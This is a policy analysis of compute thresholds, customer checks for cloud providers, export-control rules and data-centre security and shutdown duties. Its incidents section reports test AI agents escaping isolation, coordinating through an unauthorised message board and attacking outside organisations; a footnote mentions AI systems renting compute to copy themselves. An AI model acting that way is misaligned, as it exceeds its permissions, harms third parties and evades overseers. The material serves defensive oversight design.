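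Counting all the compute used to train a model can make it unclear who is responsible. If a second company takes an open-weight model that used 6 × 10^25 operations and adds 5 × 10^25 of its own, the FRONTIER Act's wording could make it a frontier developer, although it did less than half the training. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. It would have applied to a developer that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a model that was already covered.

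SB 1047 also required the original training to cost more than $100 million. This condition protects small developers, but a fall in computing prices can put the same model outside the law. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million H100-hours. The run would cost $139 million at an assumed $2 an hour, which is above the threshold, but only $69 million at $1 an hour. The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers avoid this problem because they are based on the company's total spending on AI development, which has risen even as the price of computing has fallen.

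Governments keep thresholds up to date in different ways. Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department tighten or loosen its reporting conditions. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53 every year and makes recommendations, according to JD Supra. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

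Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the figures at least every two years but could only raise them. This rule would let the department remove older models from the law as the frontier advances, and it would assure small companies that an agency could not extend the law to them. But it fits badly with the bill's aim of covering the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. If efficiency gains made a 10^25 model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon, the department could not lower the threshold to include it, and Congress would have to pass another law.

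Whether a regulator should raise or lower the compute threshold over time depends on what the rule is for. A regulator that wants to follow only the few most advanced models has to raise it as training runs grow, while one that wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to lower it as that ability takes less compute to produce, so a single threshold cannot do both. The EU's power to designate individual models is a reasonable solution for developers, but it depends on the Commission learning about models that fall below the reporting threshold.

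The threshold for capacity reports can be much lower than the one for safety duties, because declaring a cluster costs far less than auditing a model. In the earlier example, a developer rented 20,000 H100s from each of five providers. Each provider's share was a fifth of the 10^20 cluster threshold at 16 bits, so none would have had to declare it if that was its whole cluster. A threshold of 10^19, equal to 10,000 H100s and about 13 megawatts, would have brought in all five. The regulator would then have known about every cluster involved, but it would also have needed the customer's name from each provider to discover that they were working on the same model.

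## Knowing who the customer is

A cloud company can give a regulator the name on a customer's account, but that name may belong to a shell company or a reseller. Banks deal with the same problem through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who really controls an account and what it is for. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar checks for AI. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips.

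American officials and legislators have since drafted three sets of rules. The Commerce Department proposed checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, and California's legislature passed checks on anyone using a very large cluster, but neither took effect. The third, the remote access rule, has been in force since 19 November 2026. It restricts how much computing power data centres outside the United States can supply to companies based in China and some other countries.

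### The steps of a customer check

The Bank Secrecy Act, as later amended, requires American banks to identify their customers and the people who own them, look harder at risky customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim adapt these duties to compute. Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks an American cloud company for 50,000 H100s. The provider would:

1. Identify the customer. It collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors and senior managers, and compares them with government registers.
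2. Find the beneficial owners, the people who own at least 25% of the company or exercise substantial control over it, whether directly or through other companies.
3. Establish the intended use in general terms and, if the customer will rent the machines to others, find out who they are.
4. Keep records of the computing power it supplied or refused.
5. Report the customer to the government if it matches a "high-risk" profile that the government has defined.
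6. Recheck if the customer buys more compute than its stated project needs, or uses it differently.

The provider may have to calculate each person's share to identify the beneficial owners. If a holding company owns 60% of the Singapore company and one person owns half of the holding company, that person indirectly owns 30% and counts as a beneficial owner. If ten unconnected investors each own 10%, nobody reaches 25%, and the provider has to ask who controls the company in practice.

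Egan and Heim expected a new federal register of company owners to help providers identify who owns shell companies. But the US Treasury exempted American companies from the register in March 2025, so providers can rely on it much less than Egan and Heim hoped.

A customer's intended use is harder to verify than the owner's identity, because a provider normally cannot see the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggest starting with the order, which specifies the type of cluster, how the chips are connected and the number of chip-hours. A customer who claims to be running a finished chatbot but orders one tightly connected cluster of 50,000 chips should at least have to explain the choice.

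The proposed high-risk profile includes companies that are on American sanctions lists, have unclear funding or have strong links to a country of concern. A provider might find such links in the owners' nationality, the location of the customer's IP addresses or large flows of data to that country. The profile also includes any request for far more compute than the current leading models need, even from an honest American laboratory, because Egan and Heim want the government to hear about sudden advances in AI as well as suspicious customers.

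They add in a footnote that identity checks might stop an AI system from renting machines on which to copy itself, because each customer would have to be a legitimate legal entity. The checks would not stop a system that persuaded a real company to open the account.

### When the full check begins

Egan and Heim would reserve the full check for customers whose total compute approaches the amount used to train a frontier model, whereas banks check every customer. In 2023 they suggested an initial threshold of about the compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models would have reached. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model at the time and had cost an estimated $50 million to train.

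For customers whose needs are not clear in advance, Egan and Heim recommend that the provider keep a running total from its bills, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and the same assumptions as in the earlier examples, the Singapore company's 50,000 H100s would reach:

- 50% after about 29 days
- 80% after about 46 days
- the full threshold after about 58 days

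The provider would have 12 days between the second warning and the threshold to complete any missing checks. If it could not, it would have to end the customer's access. This should rarely be necessary. Egan and Heim point out that customers usually negotiate orders of this size with a sales team and reserve the chips in advance. They also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it from the start.

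The count includes experiments, so the total can be two to four times what the finished model needed, according to Egan and Heim. A customer that reached 10^26 FLOP might therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This makes the check stricter than a rule that applies the same threshold to single training runs. A legislature would still have to decide over what period to add up the compute.

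The scheme has two purposes, export control and safety. Egan and Heim would prohibit providers from supplying above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List without a licence. If the government made safety practices compulsory for frontier developers, providers could also confirm that a customer followed them before granting access. The rules governments later drafted mostly pursued one purpose or the other.

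Banking also shows that such a law can exist for years with little effect. Regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply and customers became more evasive.

### The Commerce Department's proposal for cloud companies

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American IaaS providers verify the identity of foreign customers, because hackers abroad were renting American servers. Egan and Heim proposed building on this order, with light checks for all customers and thorough checks for those near the frontier. The department's proposed rule of January 2024 had a similar structure but applied only to foreign customers.

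A provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers. The provider would first have established whether a new customer or any of its beneficial owners was foreign. If so, it would have verified their identity and recorded their contact details, means of payment and IP addresses. The requirement would have applied to accounts of any size, so a foreign student renting one server would have gone through the same process as a foreign AI laboratory.

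The duty to report large training runs came from Executive Order 14110. If a provider knew that a deal with a foreign customer could lead to someone training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks, it would have had 15 days to tell the department about the customer and the run. The department planned to define the technical conditions for such a model separately, so that it could update them as the technology changed.

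American providers would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran similar identification programmes, and to stop supplying any that did not. A foreign cloud company that used its own machines and resold no American service would have had no duty.

The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and the proposal appears to have gone no further. The revocation left the 2021 order in place, so the department could still finalize the identity-check requirements under that order, but probably not the requirement to report AI training.

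### The cluster provision in California's SB 1047

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers for model-safety reasons. The requirement would have covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. Operators would have had to run the same checks on domestic and foreign customers, because a model's danger does not depend on where its developer is based.

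The duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat these checks before each further use on that scale
- log the IP addresses from which the customer gained access, with dates and times
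- keep records of its checks for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to promptly shut down everything used to train or run the customer's models

The test was whether the compute would be sufficient for training, whatever the customer used it for. An operator would therefore have checked a large customer that only ran finished models, and did not have to classify the work before knowing whether the law applied.

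The bill required providers to identify the customer but did not expressly require them to identify its beneficial owners. A shell company with genuine papers and a plausible business purpose might therefore have passed the check. The bill's shutdown requirement was stronger than anything in the federal proposal, which would have let the Commerce Department restrict certain foreign accounts but did not require providers to prepare for an emergency.

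### The remote access rule

American export controls stopped companies in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could apparently still rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for the chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where new data centres served Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power as a service.

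The remote access rule changes this by adding section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while the bureau collects comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the deadline for comments as 19 January 2027. Lawyers dispute whether the bureau has legal authority for the whole rule.

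Section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the company doing so has "knowledge" that they are going to a certain kind of data centre. This is any data centre outside the United States that provides, or will provide, covered companies with access to more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, the sum of the scores of all the chips concerned. National Law Review uses an exact score of 15,832 for the H100:

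12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre therefore exceeds the limit with 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, which together draw about one megawatt. With Nvidia's newer B300, 223 chips are enough. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, but it never took full effect, and the new rule formally repeals it.

TPP measures speed, so the limit depends on how many chips covered companies can use at once. Renting 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, while renting 700 for five years does not, although the longer rental delivers over 200 times as much computing. Under Egan and Heim's threshold, which adds up FLOP, the longer rental would exceed the limit and the shorter one would not. Checking the number of chips is simpler, but that number is a poor guide to how large a model the customer could train.

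**Linked data centres.** An operator cannot stay under the limit merely by dividing the chips between buildings, because the bureau adds up the access at "linked data centers". These are separate sites connected, physically or digitally, so that they share resources and workloads as one system. If two linked sites each provide Chinese companies with 400 H100s, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the rule applies. Unlinked sites count separately, but they would be less useful for a single large training run.

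**Covered companies.** A company is covered if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in Macau or a country in the regulations' Group D:5. The group consists of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company but not the Shanghai office of a French company.

The bureau expects customer checks to go further than this definition and establish whether people or companies based in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. The rule's preamble gives restructurings and spin-offs as the reason, a concern familiar from Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese games business. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the requirement as making control relevant to who counts as an ultimate parent. Jones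 Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes all companies owned or controlled from these countries as covered. The definition refers only to headquarters, so it is unclear how the rule treats a Singapore company in which a Chinese investor holds 40% and two board seats.

A chip seller has to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to show it to the bureau. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller has "knowledge" unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. A seller therefore gains nothing by not asking about the checks, and a data centre that protects its customers' anonymity may find it hard to buy more chips.

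**Possession and later changes of use.** The rule continues to apply after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. The chips stay where they are, but the bureau treats the change to a restricted use as a "transfer (in-country)" that needs its authorisation. According to WilmerHale, the duty applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, even if they did not import it, with no exception for American companies' data centres abroad.

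A second National Law Review (2026) article says that the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must obtain the authorisation. Like the wording of Executive Order 14110, this list does not settle which company should apply for it if several qualify. An exporter that ships chips without a licence must at least warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

**Existing services.** A data centre that was already providing covered companies with "significant" computing power must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to continue. Otherwise, it may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, though the bureau seems to mean the 12,000,000 limit. The rule also does not identify which prohibition a data centre would break by continuing without a licence.

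No licence is needed if the data centre provides covered companies with computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that a shopping site uses to rank its products. The exporter must still report the arrangement to the bureau. The system's only purpose must be to rank, filter or suggest, and it may not generate new content. A Chinese retailer that also ran a chatbot on the same rented chips would presumably lose the exception. An operator could find the chatbot hard to detect without looking closely at the workload.

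Some smaller data centres may need a licence under a 2023 control. The bureau now interprets it as covering any data centre built with advanced chips where a company from a listed country has remote use of more than 50% of the compute. For example, a Chinese company renting 600 of a site's 1,000 H100s would be below the 12,000,000 limit but above the 50% threshold. The bureau maintains that the control always had this meaning.

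The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports monthly on the parties, their parents, the products, the quantities and the total processing performance (TPP). The bureau could use those reports to see where chips are accumulating even when no licence is needed.

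BIS (2026) describes the aim of these rules as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rules do not test whether a model is safe. The limit of 758 H100s covers many customers that no frontier-safety law would, because at 40% utilisation that many chips would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A British laboratory with no Chinese connections could train a model in Norway without coming under section 744.24, however dangerous the model was.

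The rule also does not apply to data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without triggering section 744.24, though other sanctions might apply. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have required the cloud company to identify that customer.

### A reseller and a customer with a hidden client

Consider two cases in which the name on the account conceals who benefits from the computing.

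In the first case, a Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them all to a company headquartered in Shanghai. In the second case, a French company with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and uses them to train a model for the same Shanghai company. The chips in each case total 15.8 million TPP.

| | Commerce proposal of 2024 | SB 1047's cluster provision | Remote access rule |
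|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed; no final rule known | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Who checks | American IaaS provider and its foreign resellers | Operator of a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Chip seller, and whoever possesses the chips abroad |
| Customers covered | Foreign customers | All customers using enough compute to train a covered model | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a listed country, including indirect access |
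| Reseller in Singapore | Reseller identifies the Shanghai company, if the reseller's supplier is American | Cluster too small; no express duty to look past the reseller | Licence needed, because access through an intermediary counts |
| French company training for Shanghai | An American provider identifies the French company, but perhaps not its client | Cluster too small; a larger one's operator would ask the business purpose | Licence needed if the seller or operator has "knowledge" of the arrangement |

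The remote access rule works best in the reseller's case. The Malaysian operator must know who rents from the reseller, because the chip seller will ask before the operator's next purchase. If the reseller refuses to name its customer, the operator cannot answer, and the seller cannot safely ship the chips. The rule therefore puts pressure on the reseller even though the chip seller has no contract with it.

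This pressure is weaker once the operator has all the chips it needs. It still needs a licence if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the reseller is supplying the Shanghai company. But an operator that asks few questions after the last delivery may learn nothing that would alert it.

The reseller could also place 500 chips in each of two data centres that share no work. Each site would then provide about 7.9 million TPP, below the limit. The Shanghai company could use both sites to run finished models with little inconvenience, though training one model across them would be harder.

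The French company would pass every identity and ownership check, since its documents are genuine and its owners are French. Only the check on intended use could reveal the arrangement. According to the preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a customer outside the listed countries that trains models for a company inside them, takes part in that training or provides models to such a company. The operator therefore has to ask the French company about its clients as well as its own identity.

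The words about providing models could apply very broadly. A French laboratory might have thousands of customers worldwide, including one Chinese company that pays for access to a finished model. Read literally, the preamble might require the laboratory's data centre to obtain a licence because of that one customer. A narrower reading would count only the chips used for the Chinese company, but a laboratory cannot easily say which part of a general-purpose model's training was for one client. The bureau could settle this in the final rule.

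If the French company's client were German, the remote access rule would not apply, however dangerous the model. An operator covered by SB 1047 would have made the same enquiries whatever the client's nationality. A government that wants both export control and model safety could use one set of identity records for both, but it would need a different limit and question about use for each.

### Objections to customer checks

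Cloud companies promise customers confidentiality, and some strengthen the promise with confidential computing. Egan and Heim expect a strong reaction to any rule that weakens confidentiality, citing the 2016 privacy dispute between the FBI and Apple. They respond that the basic check needs only company documents, chip-hours and information from the order. The home addresses and identity numbers of a customer's owners are still personal data, but banks already hold the same details.

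This reply is less convincing for the remote access rule. An operator may have to find out who will receive a customer's model, or whether a recommendation system contains a generative component. It also has to share information about its customer checks with the company that sells it chips, which may have competing commercial interests. The bureau could reduce this risk by letting operators send it the sensitive details directly and giving the seller only a confirmation.

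**Cost.** Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 on compliance with rules against financial crime, and institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion. Egan and Heim expect checks on compute customers to cost far less because only a few large providers and customers would be above a frontier-level threshold. A company negotiating a contract for tens of millions of dollars can probably supply a list of its owners without much trouble.

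The 2024 proposal would have lost much of this advantage by covering every foreign account. The remote access rule covers fewer customers but reaches much smaller data centres than Egan and Heim had in mind. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that several customers may share the same machines, work may move between connected sites, and intermediaries may hide who benefits. An operator with one megawatt of chips may need lawyers and engineers to work out whether it is above the limit. It could avoid some of this work by keeping covered customers on a fixed set of machines below 12,000,000 TPP.

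**Lost business.** As with provider reporting, customers who dislike the checks can take their business to another country. Egan and Heim warn that a complete ban on renting to China would push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. They prefer supervised access because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip. They would prohibit large-scale access only for companies on the Entity List.

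The remote access rule is much stricter, since it covers every company with headquarters in a listed country. Its defenders can reply that it permits access below the limit, that the bureau will consider each licence application individually, and that cutting off a customer does not take back a model the customer has already trained. The rule applies to American chips wherever they are, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by moving from an American cloud company to a Malaysian one, unless it uses chips outside American control. The more of those chips there are, the stronger Egan and Heim's warning becomes.

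For the long term, Egan and Heim recommend an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards for banks and publishes lists of countries with inadequate safeguards. If the main countries with data centres applied similar checks, a provider would lose fewer customers by being careful. Countries that want to attract data centres may not agree, particularly if the purpose is to restrict China rather than to make AI safer.

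Investors in the data centres and their lenders will also bear some of the cost. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that a delayed or refused licence can reduce a project's revenue and the value of the lender's collateral. A bank that lends against a data centre in Thailand because it expects rent from a Chinese company therefore has a financial reason to read the customer checks first.

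## Security, shutdown and incident duties

A customer that passes every identity check can still cause harm from inside a data centre. Thieves may steal its model, or it may lose control of an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some safety duties therefore apply to the site (its building, machines and networks), whichever models run there. The table lists five such duties and what each party can do towards them.

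| Duty | Landlord | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect hardware and model weights | Guards the building and controls entry | Secures the machines, firmware and network | Limits which staff and programs can read the weights |
| Keep customers' systems apart | Can give each tenant a locked hall or cage | Separates accounts, machines and networks | Separates its own projects and tests |
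| Stop a workload | Only by cutting power or cables to a hall | Can stop one job or one account | Can stop one model or agent at every site it uses |
| Preserve logs | Entry records, camera footage, power readings | Records of access, network traffic and machine use | Records of what a model did and who approved it |
| Report incidents | Break-ins, fires, power failures | Intrusions, suspicious traffic, failed separation | Stolen weights, agents that exceed their permissions |

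The operator can contribute to every row, but needs others to complete the work in each. It depends on the landlord's guards because software gives much less protection against someone who can open a machine. It also cannot tell whether an agent has exceeded its permissions unless the developer has told it what they were.

### Security standards for a site

The research institute RAND published a scale for the security of model weights in 2024. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues defined five security levels by the kind of attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

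- SL1: an amateur
- SL2: a professional who attacks opportunistically
- SL3: a criminal syndicate or an insider
- SL4: a leading state hacking group in its ordinary operations
- SL5: one of the most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* judged that SL5, the highest of its five security levels, was out of reach at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies. The scale is for developers, but many of its measures are physical or concern the network, so a developer that rents its machines cannot reach the upper levels without the data-centre operator's cooperation.

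One such measure is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 10^12 bytes. The time needed to copy it out would be:

- over a line of 10 gigabits per second: 8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
- over a line limited to 1 megabyte per second: 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days

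The slower line can still carry several hundred pages of plain text a second, which may be enough for a small group of users. It would not suit a site that trains a model jointly with other sites, because the sites must exchange large amounts of data.

A legal duty to secure AI models would have precedent. American data centres must already take particular precautions if they hold health records or arms-related data, as Heim and colleagues point out. Heim and colleagues propose protecting a model's architecture, algorithms and training data as well as its weights.

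The US government has already set security conditions for some AI data centres through an export programme. In October 2024 the Commerce Department began offering "validated end-user" status to data centres abroad, which would let them import advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required applicants to describe their physical security, staff access rules, plans for logging and handling incidents, and how much compute each use would need. Applicants also had to list their current and potential customers, and their governments had to give assurances about safe use.

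The department would then set conditions for each site. These could include on-site reviews by American officials and a limit on the compute supplied to countries of concern. Twice a year, the data centre would report its stock of chips, its customers and how it was using its compute. The laws on frontier developers do not require data centres to report their compute use.

A data centre accepted these conditions voluntarily in return for chips. The rule set no fixed security level and did not expressly require the data centre to be able to stop a workload. It is unclear whether the programme remains open in this form. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since repealed, was meant to replace the programme with two new authorisations.

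The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 sets cyber-security duties for providers of data-centre services, whether or not their work involves AI. It covers colocation sites but excludes a data centre that a company owns and runs only for its own purposes. The duties normally apply only to providers that are at least medium-sized. These providers must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

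Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament in October 2026, would add data centres to the essential services that existing rules cover. The UK government's policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, gives the threshold as 1 megawatt of installed computing equipment, or 10 megawatts for an "enterprise" site that its owner runs solely for its own needs. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* describes this as mirroring the EU's NIS2 directive. That is true for colocation, but the bill goes further than NIS2 for large in-house sites. Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation* nevertheless describes the bill as much more limited than the directive overall.

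At the power draw used in earlier examples, 1 megawatt powers about 800 H100s and 10 megawatts about 8,000. A laboratory that owns a cluster of just under 10 megawatts would have no duties as a data-centre operator, although the cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a year. If an SPV owned the same site and leased it to the laboratory, the enterprise exception would presumably not apply and the threshold would be 1 megawatt.

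The bill defines a data-centre service as a physical structure with a data hall, power, cooling and security systems. This helps clarify who "operates" a site such as Abilene. If that campus were in Britain, the company running the building would probably have the data-centre duties, while Oracle would come under the separate rules for cloud services.

Operators would have to manage security risks, limit the effects of incidents and report significant ones to Ofcom, the communications regulator. They would also have to report near misses, which are incidents that could have had a significant impact. Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* gives the deadline for the first notice as 24 hours.

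Singapore's parliament passed a similar law on 7 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*, about two thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence, because they use at least 10 megawatts or earn at least $100 million a year from users in Singapore. The licence covers physical security and recovery from fires, floods, power cuts and faulty system settings. Amendments to a second law add a duty to report cyber incidents.

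These laws aim largely to keep services running. A thief can copy a model's weights without interrupting any service, which makes the theft harder to notice than an outage. Regulators that care about frontier models would have to add requirements for detecting theft and limiting what leaves the site.

### What the 2026 incidents mean for operators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the exchange lasted several days before anyone noticed.

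According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source four days later, on 20 July.

Anthropic then checked its own tests and disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured evaluations, some as early as April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Such events are rare. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that one laboratory found six in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a laboratory running a million evaluations a year should still expect about 43.

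**Isolation.** In both companies' cases, the barrier between the test and the outside world did not work as the developer intended. An operator could provide a second barrier by blocking all outgoing connections from a test cluster except those the developer has listed. The operator would control this block, so a mistake in the developer's test software would not remove it. The developer could still list too many connections, so the operator and developer should check the isolation together before a dangerous test begins. They should also check the connections between machines inside the cluster, because OpenAI's agents communicated with each other as well as with the internet.

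On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the cyber-security agency CISA and the National Security Agency published ten practices for responding to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The practices are voluntary (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*) and are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. CISA and its partners had earlier advised organisations that only use agents to limit the agents' access and monitor them continuously.

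According to Lebanon24, the October guide calls for logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, with reliable timestamps. The logs should include actions the system refused, and the agent should have no access to the monitoring tools. A data-centre operator can help by keeping a copy of the network records where neither the customer nor its agents can reach it.

These logs can be very large. Research by a security company, cited by Lebanon24, found that coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks in response to 132,000 user requests, or nearly ten commands per request. An operator would save a lot of storage by keeping only the time, account, destination and volume of each connection, and leaving the detailed record of commands to the developer. The retention period also matters, because Anthropic's earliest incidents were more than three months old when it disclosed them,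 so network records deleted after 30 days would have been no help.

**Notification.** The victim of an attack usually sees an internet address that belongs to a cloud company, and only that company can link it to a customer. An operator that receives a credible complaint should therefore preserve the relevant logs, alert the customer within hours and give the victim a contact. This duty would require little work, and it might have shortened the delay in July.

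Existing incident laws do not clearly require operators to report an attack that an AI agent launches from their data centre against someone else. These laws were drafted around attacks on a data centre, but in this case the data centre itself may be working perfectly. The British bill might cover such an attack under its last category, any other incident with a significant impact in the UK. An outgoing attack is harder to classify under NIS2 because the operator's own service has suffered no damage.

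The US guide covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that could undermine human oversight and that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. It excludes cases in which someone has planted malicious instructions or tampered with the model. The same security company objects, in an article it sponsored, that investigators rarely know the cause at the start. The objection seems right for a data-centre operator, which sees only the traffic. Its duty to report should depend on what the agent did, and investigators can establish the cause later.

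The British government is considering similar changes. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) summarises an announcement of 12 October that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, and that the government will look at near-miss reporting. An amendment to the bill followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says that secondary legislation and industry consultation will come later.

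### Shutdown as a duty

The ability to stop a workload is a technical requirement that operators can meet in advance, but who may order them to use it is a political question that Britain was debating in the autumn of 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to add a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government resisted, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

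Ministers have nevertheless explored powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, as *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September. In October, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticised a new government clause for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

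Restricting access to a model and shutting down the machines that run it have different effects. If British users lose access to a model that runs in Texas, the model keeps running. If a minister orders a British data centre to stop its copy, users may be connected to a copy abroad. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) links the peers' demand to Britain's dependence on foreign technology, which would limit what such an order could achieve.

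**The order of steps.** An operator does not have to start by cutting the power. It could stop a workload in stages:

1. Block its connections to outside systems.
2. Cancel the passwords and access keys it can use.
3. Pause the job and save the contents of the machines' memory.
4. Close the customer's access.
5. Cut the power to the hall.

Blocking the network can stop an attack on outsiders almost at once and leaves the evidence in place, whereas cutting the power destroys whatever is in memory. According to Inc. Russia, the American guide also begins its response with isolation and cancelling credentials, followed by rebuilding the affected systems and working out how far the damage has spread. The guide recommends testing the restart procedure in advance and recording what risk remains when work resumes.

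An operator often cannot complete the second step alone. In October 2026 OpenCode, a company whose hosted service stored customers' keys to outside AI services, told some users that their keys had leaked. Lebanon24 notes that only the account holder, who may not know about the leak, can cancel such a key, and only through the company that issued it. If an agent has passed on a copy of a key, the account could remain open to misuse even after the operator has stopped every machine the agent was running on.

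**Speed.** The time allowed for a shutdown should depend on the harm. If 700 agents each take one action every ten seconds, they take 4,200 a minute and about 250,000 an hour. An order that passes through several offices would come too late, so the operator needs staff on duty who can block network access within minutes. Shutting down a training run whose only fault is a missing registration can wait a day or more while the regulator hears the developer's explanation. California's SB 1047 would have required a prompt shutdown without distinguishing between these two cases.

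Limits on outgoing data would also give operators more time to stop a theft. On the 10-gigabit line in the earlier example, a thief would have the whole model in 13 minutes, so even a quick shutdown might come too late. With a limit of 1 megabyte per second, an operator that reacted after an hour would have lost less than 0.4% of the weights.

Stopping a training run does limited damage because developers regularly save the model's state and can resume from the last copy. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, pausing 100,000 H100s for a day wastes about $4.8 million, but nobody outside the company depends on the run finishing that day.

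Stopping a model that customers are using can be far more harmful. When two data centres serving a British hospital trust failed in a heatwave in July 2022, most clinical IT systems at three hospitals went down, and the trust had £1.4 million in unplanned technology costs, according to the UK government. An operator would need to know in advance which of its customers run hospitals or emergency services, and keep them off machines it might have to shut down.

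Shutdown also conflicts with continuity laws. The British bill would require operators to keep essential services running, so the law should make clear that an operator does not breach this duty by following a valid order. Many cloud systems automatically restart work at another site when one fails, so a dangerous workload could restart in another country a minute after the operator stops it. The shutdown duty should therefore include turning off this automatic transfer for that workload.

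A shutdown system that can quickly disable a frontier laboratory is an attractive target for misuse. A hacker could forge an order, a cloud company could use a false alarm to hurt a competitor, and a government could shut down a service it dislikes. Operators can guard against the first two by requiring two people to approve each order, confirming it through a separate channel, and keeping a record that the customer can later see.

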